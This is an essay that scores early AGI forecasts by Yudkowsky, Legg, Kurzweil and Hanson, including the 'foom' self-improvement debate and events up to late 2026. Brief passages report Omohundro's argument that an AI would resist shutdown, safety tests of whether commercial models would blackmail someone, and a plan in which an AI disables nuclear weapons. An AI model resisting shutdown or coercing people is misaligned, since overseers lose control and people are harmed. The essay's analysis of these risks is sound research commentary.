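By October 2001, Yudkowsky was even more confident, giving a 90% chance that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020. He would extend the range to 2025 if nobody made an organised effort, "but that's it". He thought it absurd to expect the singularity in 2050 unless there was a nuclear war or a revolt against machines. He accepted that his forecast could prove wrong, and wrote that he was exposing himself to "the test of fire".

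He once explained that he got this range by starting with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The range still depended on that guess, so if the guess was far too early, the range would also be too early.

Garfinkel argues that these forecasts show a habit of making dramatic claims with too much confidence, and that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky's later estimates of the danger from AI. He acknowledges that he chose unfavorable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky was very young at the time, had called the 2001 date a guess, and had long since disowned his views from that period. Another reader answered that disowning a bad prediction does not remove it from someone's record.

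The defence works better for the institute's estimate than for Yudkowsky's October 2001 message, in which he gave a probability and invited people to hold him to it. He did learn from the experience, and twenty years later he wrote that he avoided naming particular years because he feared that any probabilities he wrote down would be worse than his intuitions.

Goertzel gave his best-known date, which was conditional, in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Nobody made the kind of effort he wanted, so he could say in 2016 that the forecast had never been tested. He had also restarted the ten years in 2014 by using much the same title for a book of essays. A forecast of this kind is useful for raising money, but it is hard to judge whether it was right.

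The people who founded the leading companies were more careful. OpenAI's founders wrote in their launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and in the Charter that the timeline was still uncertain. In his 2017 essay on merging with machines, Altman repeated other people's guesses instead of giving his own. As far as is known, Hassabis had not named a year by 2020. He has since said that DeepMind's founders saw AGI as a twenty-year project, which would mean about 2030, but this is a recollection.

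### How Legg reached 2025

Legg explained his reasoning in more detail than the others, gave probabilities, and repeated the forecast often enough for people to check whether it changed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he began with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He expected them to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Desktop computers were improving too, and he had read that graphics cards could train some neural networks about a hundred times faster than standard processors.

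He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because researchers could try more ideas and use less efficient algorithms. His forecast for supercomputers was a little early. Frontier was the first machine to officially reach 10^18 operations per second on the standard test, in 2022.

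Legg was working alongside neuroscientists at University College London, and what he learned there made him hopeful about the algorithms. The brain seemed to learn from rewards by a method that AI researchers already used, called temporal difference learning. This method corrects a prediction as soon as a better one is available, without waiting for the final result. For example, someone who expects to wait twenty minutes for a bus can revise the estimate after seeing on a sign that the bus is five minutes away.

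He thought each such discovery hinted at which designs could work, and that these hints were rapidly narrowing the search. He expected the hardest part to be the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception and thought. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to do the cortex's job, though he did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex soon.

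Shulman objected that people with similar knowledge disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed a good reason to be 90 percent sure that AGI would arrive within an eighteen-year window. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind at MIT, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied. He thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was shaky and speculative, and that the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience. That was a reason for Legg to prefer his own view, but it doesn't explain why he was so confident.

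### Mode, mean and median

Legg gave 2025 as the mode of his forecast and 2028 as the mean. People often quote either as "his date", but they measure different things, and neither is the median, the year by which he thought AGI was more likely than not.

Forecasts of AGI are often lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but could arrive very long after it. The mode, median and mean of a lopsided forecast can therefore differ. Suppose a builder's last five jobs finished 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 days late. The mode, or most common delay, is 1 day, and the median, or middle delay, is 2 days. The mean, which is the total divided by five, is 3 days because one very late job raises it. Legg noticed the same effect in his own forecast when he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s had pulled his mean later than 2025.

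At the end of 2011, he said his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Under this forecast, AGI is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it.

The two dates he gave are enough to work out the rest of the curve. Measured from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean is 18. For a log-normal curve with parameters μ and σ:

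mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is e^μ, or about 17 years, which is near 2027. Excluding 5 percent at each end leaves a 90 percent range of about 2020 to 2040.

In 2009, Legg gave his 90 percent range as 2018 to 2036. This may not be a mistake, because a 90 percent range can be chosen in more than one way. The shortest span that contains 90 percent of the curve runs from 2018 to about 2037.

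His figures for a late arrival did change. When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His 2009 range had left at most a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2036. His 90 percent date had therefore moved at least fourteen years later, while the middle of his forecast had hardly changed.

These answers also conflict with Legg's statement at the end of 2011 that nothing had changed. Under the log-normal curve, the chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 is less than 1 percent. He had probably thought much harder about the most likely dates than about the unlikely ones, so the middle of his forecast deserves more weight than its ends.

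Legg also made a shorter-term prediction. At the end of 2011, he expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned, and would solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had systems that could do each of these things separately, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single neural network that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it could not process sound. Legg was therefore a few years early, but roughly right about what such a system would do.

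### Is AGI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away. That is far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to the date, but close enough to make the work seem important. Legg's dates were 16 and 19 years away when he published them, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away in 2005, so both men's forecasts seem to fit the pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them included a date for AI of about human ability. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

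Predicted dates for AGI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but many predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as coming from experts (34 percent) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as coming from non-experts (39 percent). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that forecasters should be much less certain.

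They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but the data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of that person's expected death.

There were good reasons to expect poor forecasts. People learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts AGI may wait decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished hard work from insight. A manager can estimate how long it will take to finish a video game, because similar projects exist, but nobody can estimate how long it will take to have an idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. Because it had been open for so long, they thought a solution was probably not close. VentureBeat's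 *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to prove it in November 2026.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that showed how each person had arrived at a prediction. One option in that column was "expert authority", which mostly meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

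Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remained after the correction, but it was strongest among people who were trying to build AGI or who wrote about the future professionally. Grace's group also removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date from AGI researchers since 2000 is 2033, compared with 2051 from other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, respectively. People who volunteered public predictions tended to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because someone who expects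 AGI soon has more reason to speak up.

AI Impacts points out that people made most of these predictions within about twenty years of one another, so they don't show that the date keeps moving away. Showing that would require the same people or the same field to say "twenty years" decade after decade. Predictions from before 2000 do look similar to later ones, but there are few of them.

Legg and Kurzweil do not fit the joke about AGI dates that keep moving, because each named a year and kept to it as it came closer. In 2023, Legg still gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, then only five years away. Goertzel is a better example, since he restarted his ten-year estimate in 2014.

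### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil made so many dated predictions that others could check his accuracy before 2029. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) split his description of 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged them in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

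They made 531 judgements, rating 27 percent of the statements true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false. They could not classify the rest. Counting true and weakly true together, the success rate was 42 percent, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was impressive for ten-year forecasts because many of them were quite specific. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would link spare computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with as much computing power as a human brain.

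Others judged 42 percent of Kurzweil's predictions correct, but he marked himself much more generously. One review that he commissioned counted 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 94 percent, and another counted 127 out of 147. The contrast led Armstrong and colleagues to trust his method, which was to extend trends in computing, more than his judgement. Those trends had continued much as he expected, but the gap between his scores and other people's suggests that he was not learning much from his mistakes.

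Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The volunteers judged only about a quarter of the statements true or weakly true, and about half false. Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images, and people to meet in virtual worlds that felt completely real. He did better on privacy, where he predicted strong encryption alongside databases that tracked almost everything people did.

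In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, thirty years later. Some readers suggested that he was right about what would happen but ten years early, which would move the date to 2039. Others suggested that everything took twice as long as he expected, which would move it to 2059. But his worst predictions were about gadgets that people had to want and buy, and those are weak evidence about how quickly AI would improve at conversation.

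### Where the dates stand in December 2026

Yudkowsky's dates have all passed. Most of the others depend on what counts as AGI.

Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and whether one already has depends on the version of the test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program and decide which was which. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. If this counts as passing, Kurzweil's prediction came true four years early. But in 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a much harder version by 2029, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

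Legg now uses two definitions of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a "minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, while a "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI to take another three to six years. To count as minimal AGI, a system must first pass tests on a large set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it must then spend months looking for something it can't do, and fail.

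On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The year he had thought most likely, 2025, has therefore passed without AGI, even by the lower standard of minimal AGI. But this is hardly a failure, because his 2009 curve gave AGI only about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

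Legg's new estimate is much bolder than his 2009 curve. Assuming AGI had not arrived by late November 2026, that curve gives it only about a one-in-seven chance of arriving before 2028. Legg must therefore be relying mainly on what he has seen AI do since 2009, and the old forecast does little to support his new figure.

Hassabis expects AGI slightly later than Legg but defines it more demandingly. In October 2026, he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could arrive in two to three years, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had said three to five years earlier in the year. He means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training an AI only on what people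 knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. His definition is closer to Legg's full AGI, so he is the more optimistic of the two despite his later date.

Altman said in the summer of 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. If they are right, Kurzweil's date of 2045 was far too late, though he had a much larger change in mind. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Axios points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers, so AI cannot yet improve itself without human help.

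AI's uneven abilities make it harder to agree on a date. In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected that by the time a machine matched people at the last job on any list, it would be far better than them at many of the others. By December 2026, AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet Legg was still waiting for a system that could do everything an ordinary person can. People may think AGI arrived some time ago or is still years away, depending on whether they judge AI by its best or worst results. Legg joked in 2009 that when AGI came, sceptics would deny it. Under his test, they would have to find a task that an ordinary person can do and the system can't.

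Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years were off by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though this pattern in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

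## What did they foresee about how AI would arrive, and what did they miss?

Besides dates, early AGI researchers forecast what sort of machine would come first, who would build it and how quickly it would improve. Most of these forecasts are harder to score than dates because they are vague and came without probabilities. Legg's are among the clearest, since he once put six of them on a single slide.

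### The Halloween Scenario

Legg showed the slide on 31 October 2009, at the end of a talk to fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood published a write-up two days later, so the list below follows Wood's wording rather than Legg's. The slide described the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that do 10^15 calculations per second, or one petaflop, are widely available.
- Researchers have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate" deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
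- Scientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.
- As a result, many groups are working on brain-like designs for AGI.
- Some of them get promising results and gain access to exaflop supercomputers, which are a thousand times faster than the desktops.
- Nobody has a practical theory of Friendly AI.

The danger was that a group would move a program of almost human intelligence from a desktop to one of these supercomputers. The program might then suddenly become superintelligent, and nobody could predict what it would do.

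Wood thought the desktop forecast was modest and uncontroversial. The forecast failed by Legg's own measure but came close by one that suits AI better. The measures differ in precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg measured desktops in single precision, which uses 32 bits. He reported that a PC with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10^13 calculations per second, so he was expecting a hundredfold improvement. Nvidia's best consumer card of 2022, the RTX 4090, peaked at about 8 × 10^13, so two of them together reached about a sixth of a petaflop. With 8-bit numbers, which are often precise enough for AI, a single card could pass a petaflop, but only by skipping zeros in the data. In the 64-bit precision used to rank supercomputers, it reached little more than a thousandth of a petaflop.

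Supercomputers reached an exaflop in 2022, about when Legg had predicted in the slide. Most specialists in 2009 expected this too, so he deserves little extra credit for it. He was further ahead in seeing why graphics cards would matter. When a reader objected that the brain needs only 30 watts and that computers were on the wrong path, he replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its speed. A chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times as many calculations for the same energy. Graphics cards were moving in this direction, and he pointed out that the brain had done the same.

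The forecast about algorithms was right in general but wrong in detail. Legg had favoured deep neural networks when most of the field preferred other methods. But researchers largely dropped deep belief networks, which learned one layer at a time, after 2012. That year AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs, showed how well a deep network could do when all its layers were trained together on graphics cards. The word "explain" was also too hopeful, because nobody can fully explain how such networks work. Legg's own example of progress was MC-AIXI, a program that had learned noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance. It never became a general system, though David Silver, one of its designers, later led the work on AlphaGo.

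Legg based the line about the brain on what neuroscientists had told him. According to Wood, they typically said they already had a decent outline of the brain's reward system and would understand it well before 2020. In that outline, certain brain cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Later experiments have mostly supported this, but neuroscientists still argue about how much it explains. The outline also mattered less to AI than Legg thought. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text, and the reward-based training that improves them came from computer science.

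Many groups did take up AGI. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), who include Legg, write that in about a decade it went from "far-fetched speculation" to a target for many of the largest AI organisations. These organisations' designs are only loosely brain-like. The organisations also got their supercomputers, mostly from technology companies. Microsoft, for example, built one for OpenAI in 2020.

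The sudden jump that Legg feared did not follow. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and far more capable, but nowhere near superintelligent. This only partly tests his fear, because GPT-2 was not close to human level.

Legg's last line was correct. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had given up on their main attempt at a theory, and the methods companies used instead guaranteed nothing about a superintelligence. One of Wood's readers had expected this, because he thought people could probably make a Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, which might be too late. Another doubted the whole timetable, since nobody had yet built anything as complex as a mouse.

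### What Legg added in 2011

When Kruel interviewed Legg two years later, he asked whether a human-level AGI would rapidly make itself superintelligent. Legg thought it more likely that its builders, who understood how it worked, would first scale it up well beyond human level. The machine would probably start to improve itself only after that. He did not know how fast the self-improvement would go. It might be very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence needed far more computing power than the last.

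Human teams have indeed done the scaling so far. But they understand their systems less well than Legg assumed, and AI began to help with the work before anyone agreed that it had reached human level.

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought some theory could be useful, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs and check that they were safe before building any.

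Most of the safety methods companies now use support Legg's view, because their inventors developed them on working systems. Some of the abstract work lasted too. Omohundro had no dangerous AI to study when he argued that a machine would resist being turned off, and researchers now test commercial models for this behavior.

Legg thought people worried too little about AI, but warned that more worry could be a "double-edged sword". He thought that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies and governments might be starting to panic in secret, and an arms race could follow.

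Legg was right that worried people could make an AGI race worse, but he expected them to panic later and more quietly than they did in the race now under way. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they were starting a rival to Google because they feared what one company might do with AGI, at a time when most mainstream researchers were not yet alarmed. After 2022, ChatGPT's success probably sped up the race more than fear did.

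Legg did less well when Kruel asked him for a milestone that would show AGI was within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from the screen and carry its understanding from one game to another. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, but it had to learn each game separately. The systems that have since come closest to AGI learned from text.

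### A basement or an economy?

Legg's doubts about how fast a machine could improve itself were central to the best-known argument in this circle. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a 2011 live debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI that suddenly leaves everyone else behind.

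Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team would find a few deep insights, combine them with published work, and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten more such insights were needed. The AI might then take anywhere from hours to a couple of years to become vastly more capable than anything else in the world.

He expected this because the AI would be improving the thing that does the improving. To illustrate, he imagined that the engineers who design computer chips were themselves programs running on those chips. Suppose the engineers need 18 months of work to double a chip's speed. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take only nine months on the calendar. The one after that takes four and a half:

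18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

On paper, the chips become infinitely fast within three years. Yudkowsky wrote the same idea as an equation, where *t* is calendar time and *y* is the amount of time the engineers have experienced:

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

This goes to infinity when *t* reaches the constant *C*. He knew physics would stop it long before then and called the example unrealistic, but he used it to argue that familiar trends are a poor guide once the researchers speed up along with their tools. He thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, and that returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to produce something gentle in between.

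Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In the 1960s, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team invented the mouse and demonstrated video conferencing. If any small group could have pulled ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

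He also thought minds were powerful mainly because of what they contained. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but people would stay in New York because so much was already there. He expected growth to speed up dramatically when machines could do most mental work, but he thought this would happen across a whole economy of firms that bought, sold and copied one another's advances. He still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and he was glad somebody was working on it.

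| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds advanced AI? | Probably a small team with deep insights | Many firms that share tools and knowledge | A few large companies that compete closely |
| What matters most? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | All of these, with far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected |
| Will AI designs converge? | No, they will stay incompatible | Yes, as in other industries | Yes, mostly on one design, the transformer |
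| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising start? | No | Yes | No |
| Will copied brains come before AI? | Probably not | Slightly more likely than not | No |
| Will one AI suddenly leap ahead? | Yes | Very unlikely | Not so far |

The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the debate's predictions one by one and put Hanson a little ahead. It said the result could range from a draw to a clear win for him, depending on how much weight each topic gets.

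Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest experiments doubled about every six months, and most of the big advances relied on it. In a discussion of the review, one of his defenders suggested that researchers in 2008 might have discovered modern methods if someone had sent them modern AI chips, but might also have got a long way with their own computers if they had received the papers describing those methods. Algorithms do matter too, but that doesn't make his estimate right, and nobody has come close to running such a mind on a desktop.

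The verdict on sharing is less clear than the table suggests. Hanson was right that designs would converge and that good ideas would spread from one company to another. But Yudkowsky also thought that even if two AIs had the same design, each would store what it learned in a way the other couldn't use. Researchers can sometimes merge two neural networks by averaging the numbers inside them, but this usually works only if both began as the same network. Otherwise, companies mostly train new models from scratch or train one model on another's written answers.

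Yudkowsky and Hanson can each also point to evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed the skill people had developed over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a good design could do without human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was a narrow task and that he had never denied such tasks could be easy. The most general systems have since come from training on vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

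Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson expected modern language models. Yudkowsky recalled that when asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", because he thought it was bad to build an AI without knowing how it worked. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Modern language models look a lot like what he dismissed, except that their data are full of human knowledge. Hanson was right that an AI would need that knowledge, but wrong about how it would get it.

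### AI that helps to build AI

The debate was about what happens when AI does AI research, which no one could observe until recently. Progress had been fast but fairly smooth. The 80,000 Hours essay *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting more useful "gradually but relentlessly" each month. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent, according to an update to the same essay.

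Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Anthropic's engineers were releasing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's own model wrote most of that code. The model could also match or beat skilled people at running experiments that someone had already specified in detail.

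Eight times as much code can lead to much less than eight times as much progress, because writing code is only part of developing a new model. Suppose it takes up half the time, and AI makes that half eight times faster. Development then takes about 56 percent as long, so it is less than twice as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to take over the other half, which includes deciding what to try.

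In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people. By September, leading laboratories were saying that this was near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

Hanson's account fits developments so far much better than Yudkowsky's does. The companies involved are large, sell their products to the public, and sometimes publish figures on how much AI is speeding them up. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes several of them racing openly towards the same goal. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that a team might be able to keep a takeoff secret for two years.

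However, he expected the leap only once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and AI is just now getting close to that. Smooth progress so far is some evidence that later progress will be smooth too, but the chip example shows how a steady trend could steepen once machines do the research. It is too early to say who was right about their main disagreement.

### Science came before AGI

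Most early researchers hoped that AGI would transform science. In Goertzel's 2009 poll, the typical forecast for when machines would do Nobel-quality work was 2045. DeepMind's founders expected AGI to come before major scientific breakthroughs by AI. Instead, AlphaFold brought a breakthrough on one important problem in biology before AGI arrived, and AI did the same in mathematics in 2026.

Early that year, AI solved an obscure problem, number 728 on a list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI 149*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who called this a milestone because the AI had worked "more or less autonomously". It had needed some feedback after its first attempt, and people later found that other mathematicians had proved similar results by similar methods. Earlier claims that a language model had made an original discovery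 had tended to turn out wrong when experts checked them. In November, according to VentureBeat, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

These results support the hope that AI would transform at least one science, and they came much sooner than most people in Goertzel's poll expected. Nobody seems to have predicted a machine that could do research mathematics but not everything an ordinary person can do.

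Mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and find out which work, much as AlphaGo Zero could check whether it had won. Littman's point that experiments take time, however fast a machine thinks, hardly matters in mathematics, but it still applies to curing cancer, which Hassabis and others had promised, because somebody has to test treatments on patients and wait for the results.

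### What almost nobody wrote down

**General ability from human text.** A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Some knowledge of motives, molecules or code helps it continue a detective story, a chemistry lesson or a computer program correctly. Researchers found that large enough models pick up a great deal of this knowledge along with grammar. Few people before 2018 expected this training to produce the most general AI in the world, and Hassabis has said it surprised him.

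There were partial exceptions. In 2006, Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia as much as possible. To compress a text well, a program has to predict it well, and Hutter thought this required intelligence. Two years later, Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky expected his AI to learn from a few programmers and then from a huge pool of electronic data. None of them described a system that would learn to hold conversations, write software and do mathematics mainly by predicting text. By 2019, OpenAI had shown with GPT-2 that a model trained to predict text could begin to translate and answer questions without specific training for those tasks. This gave people who were paying attention in the last two years of the period a good clue about how AI would arrive.

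Most early stories about AGI left out chat products for everyone. They took place in a laboratory, and the public found out at the end. In Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, the world would learn of the AI only when it disabled the nuclear weapons. As late as 2019, OpenAI planned to build AGI first and then work out how to earn money. More than a billion people now use AI, and many know it as a program they chat with about homework, recipes or their health.

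Kurzweil came closest, though he was a few years early. In 1999, he wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities and would use them as companions and teachers. In 2017, Altman suggested that people might merge with machines by becoming close friends with a chatbot, although he was not describing a business.

These products changed the politics of AI as well as its finances. They let ordinary people form their own opinions of AI years before anything everyone would call AGI, which early writers on safety had rarely expected.

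**Safety research on commercial models.** Yudkowsky wanted something like a proof before anyone built an AI, and Goertzel wanted to experiment on artificial toddlers. Steinhardt was more accurate in 2013, when he expected companies to work on teaching goals to AI because their products would need it. But hardly anyone pictured researchers testing whether a product with millions of customers would blackmail somebody. Such tests give researchers far more evidence than they expected to have, and they often study a model while its maker is selling it.

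### Earlier attempts to keep score

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel questioned how much Yudkowsky's forecasts should be trusted, criticising both his early dates and his side of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had argued that a brain needs few genetic instructions and has a fairly simple-looking structure, and that a small change in design separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel thought these were weak reasons to expect a small team with little computing power to transform the world almost overnight. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments about the danger of AI as more rigorous than they were, since many of them relied on a very sudden takeoff.

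Garfinkel slightly overstated one part of the case. He wrote that Yudkowsky had found it plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once AI had developed nanotechnology. The figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after some years of slower progress. Yudkowsky's forecast was still extreme.

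One commenter was amazed that anyone could look at the success of deep learning and think it supported Hanson. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had overestimated how many separate parts AI would need, but still thought Hanson had been closer to the truth on computing power and data. In a later comment, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended more fully his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or left it out. He also pointed out that a thinker may have unusually good ideas and still put unreliable probabilities on them, a distinction his critics tended to blur.

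Eleven days after Garfinkel's post, Karnofsky published *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), a review of predictions by three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious. In 1964, for instance, he predicted that people would study documents and read passages from books on the screens of their phones. Arthur C. Clarke did about as well on easier predictions, and Robert Heinlein got about 35 percent right. Karnofsky thought this was a respectable record for forecasts that often looked fifty years ahead. He added that comparing modern AI forecasts to these predictions was unfair to the modern ones, which involved much more work.

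In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started instead from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the people himself. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that their record was quite bad overall, and that this was a reason to doubt current efforts to plan for the distant future. The two disagreed partly because they looked at different people.

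*Futurism's Track Record* reports that futurists have usually been better than the educated public at judging what technology could eventually do, but too optimistic about when, and no better than anyone else at predicting its effects on society. The early AGI researchers mostly fit this pattern, although Legg is an exception on timing. They were right that machines could become far more capable than their colleagues believed, but were much worse at predicting who would use them and why.

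### Hindsight and survivors

People who score old forecasts already know what happened, which makes vague statements look better or worse than they should. When Hanson referred to "content" in 2008, he meant something closer to a hand-built store of knowledge than to the text companies now use to train language models. A reader would give him too much credit by assuming he meant training text, and too little by thinking only of Cyc, a project to build such a store by hand.

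Forecasters' memories have the same problem. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, and said that GPT-3 had proved him more than right about how far simple designs could generalise. The 2023 reviewer searched the 2008 debate for this argument and could not find it. Yudkowsky had made related points and may have made this one elsewhere, but it can't count as a 2008 forecast unless somebody finds the text.

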